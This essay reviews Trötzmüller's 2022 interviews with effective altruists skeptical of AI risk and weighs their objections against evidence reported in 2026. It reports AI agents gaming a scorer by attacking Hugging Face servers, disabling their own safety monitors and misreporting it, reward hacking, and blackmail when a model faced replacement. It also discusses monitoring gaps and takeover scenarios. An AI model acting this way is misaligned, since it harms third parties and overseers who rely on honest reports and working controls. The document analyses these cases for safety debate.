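# Lukas Trötzmüller's 2022 interviews with effective altruists who doubt AI safety arguments

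## What was the survey, and whom did it interview?

Lukas Trötzmüller published *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the effective altruism movement's online discussion site, on 18 July 2022, about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He interviewed 22 members of the movement who doubted that AI could plausibly cause human extinction, or who thought their community overemphasized the danger. He sorted their objections under 37 headings, with 20 giving reasons to think the risk is implausible and 17 giving reasons to think AI safety is overrated as a cause.

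Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Its members call themselves EAs. Much of its work is in global health. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, an introduction on the movement's website, more than 150,000 donors have used the research of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to give over $2 billion to causes such as malaria nets, saving an estimated 340,000 lives. Olvera (2026), writing from inside the movement in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, says EAs compare causes by asking how many people the work would help, whether anyone else is already doing it, whether it would happen anyway, and whether it works when tested. In EA shorthand, a good cause is important, neglected and tractable. Tractability is how much of a problem additional work or money would solve.

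EA took up AI safety, the attempt to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, by the same reasoning. The argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that humans can do. If developers build AGI, or something well beyond it, without solving alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, the system will work toward some other goal. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off, so gathering power and resisting correction would help the system reach its goal. If it is capable enough, people may fail to stop it. EAs class this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky did much to spread the argument, and some of Trötzmüller's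 interviewees name them.

By mid-2022, leading EA organisations took the argument for AI risk very seriously. *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (Hilton, 2022), published six weeks after Trötzmüller's post, set out the position of 80,000 Hours, an EA career-advice organisation that considered AI a bigger threat to humanity's long-term flourishing than any other issue it knew of. The article put spending on reducing the worst risks at around $50 million in 2020, against billions spent on making AI more capable. It estimated that about 300 people worked directly on the problem, two-thirds of them on technical research. It gave its weakest rating to tractability, judging the problem "moderately" tractable. An EA could therefore accept that the danger was real but still resist the cause because they doubted that more people or more money would help.

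### The entry rule

Trötzmüller had been president of EA Austria in 2021 and had co-founded the local group EA Graz. He had studied AI safety for about 150 hours and believed that AGI posed a substantial existential risk this century. In casual conversation with other EAs, he kept meeting people who doubted this. He thought some of them reasoned well, while others relied on arguments already refuted in texts they hadn't come across. He wanted to help people explain AI safety better, so he did not select only the strongest arguments against it, and he asked readers to treat even the plainly mistaken ones as data about where explanations fail.

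Trötzmüller screened people with two questions. The first was whether the development of general AI could plausibly lead to human extinction, leaving aside cases where bad actors deliberately use AI as a tool. The second was whether AI safety is overrated as a cause area within EA. People qualified if they answered no to the first, yes to the second, or both.

| Could AI plausibly cause extinction? | Is AI safety overrated in EA? | Qualifies? | A view that fits |
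|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | The danger is fanciful and the money belongs elsewhere |
| No | No | Yes | AI will not kill everyone, but safety work earns its present share for other reasons |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The danger is real, but the field has enough people or cannot do much |
| Yes | No | No | The danger is real and deserves at least the attention it gets |

A "skeptic" in this survey is therefore anyone in the top three rows, including a person who thinks AI could well kill everybody. In a reply to a comment, Trötzmüller wrote that he "had a lot of people" answer yes to the extinction question. He had planned to publish how the answers split but gave up, because most interviewees kept returning to extinction in complicated ways when discussing whether the cause was overrated. He again described the 22 interviewees as skeptical of either the arguments for existential risk or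 the importance of working on it in *AI Safety Arguments* (Trötzmüller, 2023), where he announced a later interactive guide.

The extinction question is also imprecise. "Plausibly" doesn't specify a probability, so one person may answer yes believing the chance is 1% and another believing it is 50%. Trötzmüller also excluded deliberate misuse, so someone who worries a lot about AI, mainly because a terrorist could use it to design a virus, could answer no and be counted as a skeptic.

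### Recruitment and interviews

Trötzmüller advertised on the EA subreddit, in the Slack channels of EA Groups and EA Germany, and in the EA Facebook group. He asked, roughly, whether people thought the risk "small or negligible" and the concerns "overblown", and said he was looking for EAs who believed AI safety gets too much attention. The invitation described people who held both views, though the entry rule required only one. An EA who feared AI but saw no use in the current work was therefore eligible but had little reason to respond.

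Vaidehi Agarwalla made this point in the comments the next day, giving the example of people who worry a great deal about alignment but do not think current approaches are tractable. Another reader held a similar view, rating the risk high and seeing no remedy short of a major cultural upheaval across the developed world. Trötzmüller replied that the sample was "biased in many ways" by where he had advertised, time zones, people answering too late, and his switch from Reddit to Facebook. He wanted a wide variety of arguments and told readers not to treat the sample as representative. He had interviewed some people who feared misalignment but thought current approaches intractable, and "quite a few" who feared it but did not want more resources for it. The wording therefore did not exclude such people entirely, but without the split that he could not produce, it is impossible to say whether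 it reduced their number.

Trötzmüller tried to understand his interviewees rather than persuade them, and raised counterarguments only when they helped him understand a position. Most of the published statements are direct quotations, slightly cleaned up. When someone spoke at length, he proposed a summary and asked for their approval. When interviewees argued against their own position, he kept the counterargument only if it helped explain the main point.

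He also left out general arguments about longtermism, the view that the effects of our actions on the very long-term future matter most. People who reject longtermism have one less reason to prioritize extinction risks over problems such as malaria. Jamie E and Moss (2024), in *EA Survey*, report that 46% of the EAs they polled in late 2022 agreed with a statement of the longtermist view and 37% disagreed. The collection may therefore omit a fairly common reason for thinking AI safety is overrated.

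Trötzmüller did not count how often each argument came up, and he warned that the number of bullet points under a heading doesn't show this. Sometimes all the points come from one person and sometimes each comes from a different person, while indented points continue the same speaker's remarks. Counting bullets would also count some remarks twice. One about the megawatts that an AGI would need appears twice under one heading, almost word for word. A sentence about the slow pace of AI development appears under two headings, once on its own and once as the opening of an argument about neuroscience.

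A commenter, jacobpfau, asked for numbers missing from the post, including which arguments were most common and which were most often an interviewee's crux, a belief that would change the person's conclusion if it changed. The commenter also asked which arguments were common only among people with little exposure to machine learning or AI safety, since an objection that fades after some basic reading needs no new effort to counter it. Trötzmüller did not answer in the thread, but his post proposes longer follow-up interviews that would help identify cruxes. These would use Double Crux, a technique in which two people who disagree look for the belief their disagreement depends on.

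Roddy MacSween suggested an easier method, which was to have skeptical and worried EAs each rank the arguments and then to compare their lists of the best ones. The comparison would at least have separated the objections that worried EAs respect from those that only skeptics respect. The comment scored 53, higher than any other under the post, but nobody in the thread took up the suggestion.

### The 22 interviewees

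Trötzmüller reported the make-up of the sample in percentages, all multiples of 5. They could be exact figures for 20 of the 22 interviewees, if two skipped these questions. They could also be figures for all 22, rounded to the nearest 5%, in which case only one set of headcounts matches them.

| | Share | People, if 20 answered | People, if 22 answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Time spent on EA each week** | | | |
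| 1 hour or less | 30% | 6 | 7 |
| 2–5 hours | 35% | 7 | 8 |
| More than 5 hours | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| More than 20 hours | 15% | 3 | 3 |
| **Total time ever spent on AI safety** | | | |
| Less than 10 hours | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| 10–50 hours | 50% | 10 | 11 |
| 100–150 hours | 25% | 5 | 6 |
| 150 hours or more | 15% | 3 | 3 |
| **Professional work with AI or machine learning** | | | |
| No | 55% | 11 | 12 |
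| A small part of the job | 20% | 4 | 4 |
| Yes | 25% | 5 | 6 |

The sample is small, so 15% is only three people on either reading. About two-thirds of the people interviewed spent five hours a week or less on EA, including reading, thinking, meeting other EAs and any high-impact career. Twelve or thirteen people had spent at most 50 hours on AI safety in their lives. The bands skip from 50 hours to 100, but the shares add up to 100%, so either nobody fell in the gap or the labels are slightly wrong.

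The five or six who worked with AI professionally included an AI developer, a data scientist, an AI entrepreneur, a machine learning student and a PhD student in computational neuroscience. Trötzmüller mentions no AI safety researcher among them. He also did not link the answers to one another or to the objections, so readers can't tell whether the people who worked with AI had read the most about its risks, or which arguments they made.

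Denise Melchin thought this limited exposure was a drawback for finding good arguments, and wrote that interviewing people who knew the debate well might have worked better. Melchin added that it is also useful to learn where a varied set of EAs stands, especially for those who build the AI safety community. Trötzmüller had that second use in mind, so Melchin's point is more a caution to readers than a criticism of his design. A weak objection in the collection is evidence that some EA held it, but poor evidence that skeptics had nothing better.

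### How they compare with other EAs

The EA Survey, a recurring poll of effective altruists, ran in November and December 2022, a few months after the interviews. About 3,000 people rated a list of causes on a five-step scale from "no resources" to "top priority". Jamie E and Moss found that global poverty and AI risk received the highest ratings, with biosecurity close behind. Engagement made a large difference. AI risk had the highest average rating among the roughly 55% who described their engagement with EA as considerable or high, while less engaged respondents rated it lower and gave more weight to poverty and climate change.

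Trötzmüller's interviewees, with their modest weekly hours, loosely fit that pattern, but hours per week are a different measure from a self-rating, and he interviewed no convinced EAs for comparison. If skeptics are less involved, that could be because time spent in EA exposes people to better arguments, or because people who find the arguments poor drift away.

Jamie E and Moss also describe a supplementary poll of about 600 EAs, run in December 2023 and January 2024. It addresses more directly whether AI risk is overrated, because respondents divided up EA's resources themselves. On average they gave AI risk 23%, a larger share than EA spent on it in 2019, according to one estimate. The researchers estimated from a model that at most about one in ten would have given it nothing.

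The next full survey was in December 2024. In *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*, Sleegers and Moss (2024) invited anyone who broadly identified with EA or had any contact with the community, "however loosely". About 1,850 people rated the causes. AI risk had drawn level with global health and poverty at the top, and roughly 70% of respondents called it a top or near-top priority. Highly engaged respondents again rated it higher than the rest. Moss, who directs research at Rethink Priorities, which runs the survey, had posted no results from a later round by late January 2026.

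The respondents rated priorities but did not say whether extinction was plausible or whether EA overrated the cause, so the other 30% is not the share of skeptics. Someone who chose "significant resources" for AI risk may have thought its current share about right, while even a respondent who chose "near-top priority" may have thought that share too large. A high rating also does not mean that a respondent expected doom. Olvera describes people who think AI is more than 50% likely to wipe out humanity as a loud minority even within AI safety.

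Neither survey included a follow-up with the 22 people Trötzmüller interviewed. In November 2023, Kabir Kumar asked in a comment on Trötzmüller's post how many of them had changed their minds since, but got no reply.

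## Why did interviewees doubt that AI would become powerful enough to threaten humanity?

Trötzmüller grouped the reasons to think extinction implausible under 20 headings, 11 of which concern how capable AI will become rather than what it will try to do. These 11 amount to three claims: AGI is a long way off, AI will not improve itself quickly, and intelligence does not bring much power. If AGI is far off or intelligence brings little power, there is not much to fear for now. Slow self-improvement is less reassuring, because it would give people more time to notice a problem but would not remove it.

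### AGI is far off

The argument for long timelines, meaning estimates that put AGI many decades away, runs roughly as follows:

1. Forecasters have predicted human-level AI for decades and have been wrong every time.
2. Current systems learn statistical patterns. General intelligence needs something more, and nobody knows what it is.
3. Getting better at learning patterns does not bring the unknown ingredient any closer.
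4. So recent progress gives no reason to expect AGI soon.

One interviewee, a translator, pointed out that people had been predicting the end of the profession for decades, yet machine translations still needed fixing. That is a fair reason to distrust forecasts, but weak evidence for any particular date, because premature predictions could precede an invention that is five years away as easily as one that is a hundred years away.

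The interviewee who said most about the missing ingredient granted that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, mimicked speech well. But they thought human intelligence came from a long struggle to survive in an environment nobody controlled, and doubted that a slightly better learning algorithm could make up for the lack of that history. They compared worrying about AGI in 2022 to worrying about it in 1997, when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The interviewee admitted that this might sound like moving the goalposts, and I think it does. If no success of statistical learning counts as evidence against the claim, it can't be refuted until someone specifies what AI will be unable to do without the ingredient.

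Some interviewees named abilities they thought AI would lack. One who worked in medicine said AI would never manage verbal and nonverbal communication with humans, and would only repeat experts' answers to complex questions. Another said AI could not think beyond the limits its designers had set.

The prediction about complex questions has failed. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new model solved two open problems in black hole physics, so it had no expert's answer to repeat. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, identifies one as a problem about the Hawking-Page transition, in which hot radiation in a certain kind of curved space turns into a black hole. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics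 problems. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar games.

Those tests have clear right answers, unlike most work, so the Remote Labor Index is a better check on whether AI generalizes to the real world. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025, and the record had reached 15.8% less than a year later. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Its two nearest rivals in the same comparison scored about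 21%, according to Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026). Hinchcliffe also warns that the index covers a limited sample of projects, so 41.3% is not the share of jobs that AI could take over.

Skeptics can reply that the best model still fails most of the projects. They can also cite Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, which gave models some of its staff's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the leading models met 65% of the criteria for human employees in October 2026. On every task, Epoch would have rejected the models' work or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

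A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

This kind of judgment is the best candidate for the missing ingredient in late 2026. But the interviewee described an ingredient that AI was "no closer" to than five years earlier, whereas the best score on Epoch's tasks rose by 17 points in a month.

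The prediction about communication is harder to settle. Hong and colleagues found that Fable 5.1, asked for a graphic, included too much information to communicate effectively, while a human designer produced a clean chart. But the interviewee had in mind talking to patients and noticing what they leave unsaid, which this test doesn't cover. AI may remain poor at that and still be dangerous, since few of the ways a capable system could do damage depend on that skill.

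Other interviewees thought nobody could build AGI until neuroscientists understood how the brain produces a mind. But engineers built working steam engines before physicists had a theory of heat, and brains evolved without anyone understanding how they work. One interviewee admitted to being surprised by how much "fancy nonlinear functions" of training data could do. The models that solved the physics problems came from the same general approach, and were built without a complete theory of the brain.

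A few interviewees suspected that civilization would collapse before anyone built AGI. This objection is stronger the longer AGI takes to build. Suppose the chance of a collapse that ends AI research is 1% a year. Over 50 years, that adds up to about 39%, which would reduce the risk from AI considerably, though civilization would still more likely than not last until AGI. Over five years, it adds up to about 5%, which would barely reduce the risk.

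### AI will not improve itself quickly

Some of the most alarming scenarios involve recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves AI systems, including itself, so that each round speeds up the next. The result could be a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to far greater ability within days or months. The interviewees' case against it can be put like this:

1. A fast takeoff requires an AI that gets better at making AI.
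2. No known training method would produce such behavior, and developers have no reason to give a system access to its own code.
3. Even a system that could improve itself would need chips, electricity and money, and people control all of these.
4. So a fast takeoff will not happen.

The doubt about training methods seems to come from imagining a program that rewrites itself as it runs. AI companies instead trained models to write software, then used them to write the software for building better models. Tom's Hardware reported in June 2026 that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. People still ran the process. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes recursive self-improvement as an AI designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet".

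METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest outside look at how much this helps. METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main result. On an index that combines many benchmarks, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

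*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Taken at face value, those numbers mean that the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. However, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

One interviewee said there was no evidence of AI improving itself, which was reasonable in 2022 but no longer is. But two years' worth of progress in one year is still well short of a fast takeoff, which requires each round of acceleration to cause the next. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

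In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, the company's own economists (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) report that human attention had become the limit on what AI agents could produce across the company. By August 2026, the agents worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee, and even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

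If AI does a share *f* of the work *s* times faster and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. When people keep a fifth of the work, even infinitely fast AI can make the whole job at most five times faster. Going faster than that means giving AI the remaining fifth too, so the human bottleneck lasts only as long as AI can't do that work or the company won't let it.

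Interviewees were right that physical resources would matter, but some pictured the AI having to acquire them itself. One described it hacking banks, hiring an actor to make fraudulent phone calls, or playing the stock market until somebody noticed and switched it off. In reality, companies compete to buy the hardware. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the record for computing power at a single data center has doubled every seven months, more than tripling each year.

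Another interviewee asked who could afford megawatts of power for an AGI when the same computers could be doing something else. For the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety capped spending at $150 per project for Claude Fable 5. That covers running the finished model, not the far larger cost of training it, but it is hardly prohibitive for work that clients had paid professionals to do. As for the physical limits of silicon, the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence does not inherently need megawatts.

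The objection about scarce resources still has some merit. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the chunks of text that models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Such a shortage could slow a takeoff considerably, but it would not stop AI at roughly human ability.

### Intelligence does not bring power

This is the most philosophical of the three claims, and faster chips or higher benchmark scores do less to settle it. Put together, the interviewees' remarks make this argument:

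1. Chance and other people's reactions decide most outcomes, so even a superintelligent AI could not predict them far ahead.
2. An AI has no body and would need human accomplices, who would attract attention.
3. It could not learn to deceive people, because that would take millions of practice rounds against simulated human minds.
4. Humanity's power comes from large-scale organization, and a single machine has none.
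5. So even a very intelligent AI could not overcome humanity.

One interviewee compared the world to the weather. Weather forecasts fail after some days, and human society is even harder to predict because people, unlike the weather, react to forecasts. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely extends the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. However intelligent AI becomes, it will run into limits like this.

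Chaos does limit long-range prediction, but this doesn't show that AI won't become powerful enough to threaten humanity, because power seldom depends on such prediction. A ship's captain cannot forecast next month's winds but can still cross the ocean by correcting course along the way. Companies and armies gain power similarly, by reacting to surprises faster than their rivals. Chaos also hampers anyone trying to stop them.

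The remarks about bodies are partly predictions. One interviewee could not see how an AGI would destroy their desk. In 2026 Mowshowitz quoted Anthropic as saying that Fable 5.2 had controlled physical robots that unscrewed a bottle cap and solved a puzzle cube, and that it had improved at robotics tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. In Anthropic's tests on a simulated two-armed robot, the model scored 64.9%, against 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Hinchcliffe, who gives those figures, adds that skill in a simulation is not the same as having a fleet of humanoid robots. An AI trying to get a desk destroyed in 2026 would still do better to pay a person than to use a robot, and that person would not need to know who was paying or why.

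The interviewee who thought AI would not learn to deceive people without a simulated world of human minds underestimated what a model can pick up without one. One of the Remote Labor Index projects required photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, while its actual 3D model was untextured and malformed. The Center for AI Safety calls the render "faked" and says that catching it requires opening the 3D file. The trick was crude and far from manipulating a government, and the evaluators caught it, but the model did produce misleading work for a human client.

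The remaining objection, about organization, is the best of these. As one interviewee observed, people have not become cleverer over the past 10,000 years. They became powerful by working together in huge numbers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar but more careful case in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that power matters more than intelligence, and that people have always used technology to increase their power. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

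They may well be right about both skills, but an AI that only matched the best human teams at everything could still outnumber them. Developers can run many copies of a model at once, so AIs can organize too. According to Hinchcliffe, a system of roughly 1,000 agents took 30 hours to turn the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. People gave those agents the job and the computers to do it on, though, and a hostile campaign would need far more independence. People could also use AI to defend themselves, but that helps only if their own systems do as they are told, which is the problem that alignment is supposed to solve.

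### Do long timelines mean investing less?

Some interviewees thought AGI was so far away that, for now, EA should spend less on AI safety than on nearer threats such as nuclear war and bioweapons, though they did not dismiss the danger. One of them thought AI safety research would make "a lot of sense" if AGI were coming in 50 to 60 years, but did not expect it within 50.

The conditional has some support. Researchers who work closer to the arrival of AGI will know much better what they are dealing with. Donors can also invest their money now and give it later; at a 5% annual return, a fund grows about sevenfold in 40 years. But training researchers and building institutions takes a long time, and nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Someone whose best guess is 50 years may still see a real chance that it arrives in 15.

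Trötzmüller asked one interviewee what would follow if AGI came in 20 years. The interviewee replied that, if convinced of that, they would "definitely" favor a lot of effort, even if it was unlikely to succeed. Their disagreement was therefore mainly about timelines. But the answer also suggests that they could support some effort without being convinced. Suppose a large effort has a 20% chance of preventing a catastrophe if AGI arrives within 20 years. For someone who thinks there is a 25% chance of AGI arriving by then, the effort has a 5% chance of preventing one. A person willing to support the effort at 20% should probably spend less at 5%, but not drop the cause.

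Twenty years from the interviews is 2042, but people now commenting on AI progress mostly talk about much earlier dates. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, though he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could hit a bottleneck. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Latent Space reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said AGI was already here. But a system that fails most Remote Labor Index projects is not obviously AGI, and Brockman's company was selling the model. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a more restrained forecast. He tried to hand over his own job to AI and it failed every task, but according to Hong and colleagues, he did not expect it to still fail them all at the end of the decade.

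These are individual judgments, and some come from people with a stake in the answer. Still, the 20-year condition would fail only if AGI arrived more than a decade later than even Ho's expectation suggests. The interviewee expected a long wait mainly because past predictions had failed and because, in their view, machine learning models might be very far from real intelligence. The second reason is much harder to defend in late 2026 than it was in 2022, and without it the interviewee's own reply implies that a large effort is needed.

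## Why did they expect advanced AI to stay safe or under control?

Even a very capable AI threatens humanity only if it works against people and they fail to stop it. Some interviewees thought developers could easily give it harmless goals, or that it would learn decent ones in training. Others expected people to supervise it, notice any hostile plan and switch it off. In 2022, the interviewees had little to rely on besides thought experiments. By late 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) had misbehaved on real computer systems, and the most serious case is relevant to nearly all of these objections.

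In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had managed to communicate. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers. The agents already had a way to produce the test's answers without solving the tasks. They attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the attack could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's scorer never made the check they were trying to get around.

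### Harmless goals

Interviewees who called alignment easy thought developers could write a reward that forbids an AI from gathering resources. One pointed out that an AI trained only to recognize handwritten numbers will never take over the world. But such a system is safe because it can do so little, so the example doesn't show that AGI, which companies want because it could do almost everything, would also be safe.

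A ban on gathering resources is also hard to write down. An assistant that books a trip spends money, collects information and asks other people for help, so developers would have to define how much of each is too much for every task. They also can't penalize violations that their scoring misses, so an agent that breaks the ban undetected loses no reward. OpenAI found that during training, an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package broke into the original, copied it and received a high reward.

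A better version of the objection relies on a core directive. One interviewee argued that an AI clever enough to prevent its own shutdown would also be clever enough to know that it had overstepped its instructions. It probably would know, but it might not stop. METR describes agents that joined the attack even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned task. OpenAI quotes one agent as reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm." The agent paused, then carried on when another agent told it to go ahead.

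The same interviewee said that the frightening stories assume an AI without guardrails, and the evidence is more favorable to this claim. OpenAI had run the test without the protections it gives to customers. When it later added the instructions and software setup that ChatGPT uses, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and a single one set up the main channel that the others used, so even very rare misbehavior can matter.

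### Decent goals by default

Other interviewees expected AI to be somewhat aligned without special effort, because it learns from human writing and would absorb some of our morality. Something like this does seem to happen. Some agents that came across the attack on Hugging Face refused to take part, and one called it "clearly unethical". When another agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, it received a reply rejecting the idea.

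But human writing also includes many stories about murderous robots. The Jerusalem Post reports that in simulated tests in 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals. In one run, it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair after reading emails that suggested it would be shut down. According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the behavior to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself. Anthropic says it has removed the behavior from newer models. That is encouraging, but it took deliberate alignment work, which would be unnecessary if the objection were right.

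A few interviewees said that a superintelligent AI would think about morality and understand why it should not exterminate us. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) quotes the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell expressing a similar doubt that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Moral understanding would keep us safe if understanding a moral reason were enough to make any intelligent being act on it. Philosophers have disputed that for centuries, and con artists often understand their victims very well but harm them anyway.

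Under the heading "Alignment is impossible", Trötzmüller collected remarks that give reasons not to expect AI to stay under control. One was that human goals conflict and change too much for anyone to align an AGI with them. Another was that we cannot exert our will on a system that is free to modify itself, so all we can do is "set it off and hope". He listed these among the reasons to think the risk implausible, but if they are right, the risk is larger. They could justify calling AI safety overrated, because they are reasons to doubt that solutions will work.

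The remark about conflicting goals is also weaker than it looks, because nearly everyone wants humanity to survive despite their other disagreements, and an AI that respected that one wish would not cause extinction.

### Human supervision

Several remarks describe AI as a tool that suggests a solution for a person to judge and perhaps for a different machine to carry out. One interviewee found it hard to imagine a commercial use in which nobody would check the AI's answer. When Trötzmüller asked whether the machine could bribe its operator, the interviewee replied that there would always be several operators.

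This was a reasonable description of many products in 2022, but companies have since built agents that both choose a solution and implement it. Companies have a motive to do this, since a person who checks every step loses much of the time the agent saves. Anthropic's economists found that the company's own staff could no longer read everything their agents wrote.

Supervisors therefore rely on more AI. METR's investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts of the Hugging Face agents, and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as "often-unreliable". Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar incidents and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This may work well enough, but it is very different from having a person judge each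 result.

Agents have also weakened supervision without bribing anyone. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases from October. One agent switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team because it had earlier been told not to send messages. Another removed a monitor while moving a program, then falsely told the user it hadn't. Both had considered whether to keep the safeguards, and treated routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation yet. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also seen several other cases of agents starting software with the monitoring off.

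### Would anyone notice a hostile plan?

One interviewee argued that taking over the world needs money and time, and that an AI could not secretly get enough of either. Powerful organizations would be watching, the interviewee said, and would resist as soon as they suspected something.

The Hugging Face attack is a small test of the first half of this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI learned what its agents had done about a week late. Together with Axios' and OpenAI's accounts, the dates are as follows:

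| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorized channel, and others reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents, but they decide the evaluation can continue |
| July 11–13 | The attack on Hugging Face peaks, without OpenAI's knowledge |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses a break-in |
| July 19–20 | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate and connect its own agents to the break-in |

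People noticed warning signs several times, but they did not stop the agents after noticing one in June. The interviewee assumed that people who became suspicious would resist, but the staff on call had to decide whether one odd event justified interrupting useful work.

Skeptics can fairly answer that OpenAI had better monitors but had not turned them on for this test. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A plot against humanity would also take far longer than a week, so people would have more chances to discover it.

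How reassuring that is depends on whether the AI is hiding what it does. The July agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, not people. Even so, METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications of what the agent had done. Some incidents also go unnoticed for months even when the AI isn't trying to hide them. In August, Anthropic discovered that a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to an outside system in January. The model had been told it was in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected it to the internet. A much wider search later found nothing else as severe.

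None of these incidents came close to catastrophe. Developers or victims detected them and contained the damage, and most were far milder than the July attack. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around restrictions on data, and says they had "minimal real-world impact".

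Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, is much less reassured. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) compares the attack with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier and writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. Cotra expects that within another six months agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, and that they might then gain control of the company and its future models. The 50% is an impression of how quickly agents are becoming more cooperative, ambitious and deceptive, and the later steps of the scenario are speculative. But interviewees who relied on scrutiny would need it to improve at least as fast as the agents.

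### Switching it off

If people do notice, they can still switch the machine off. One interviewee thought modern security would probably make it impossible for an AI to prevent this. This has been true so far. The July agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's research infrastructure, but the company was still able to stop the test runs. Swoboda and colleagues object that a superintelligence could prepare for a shutdown by copying itself elsewhere or making itself indispensable to power grids and banks.

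One interviewee made the more technical objection that an AI would have no reason to resist being turned off. They accepted that an AI could follow a plan with many steps, but denied that "don't get turned off" could be one of those steps under anything like current methods. Developers, they argued, would first have to penalize shutdown in training, for example by giving interrupted runs a low score instead of leaving them out.

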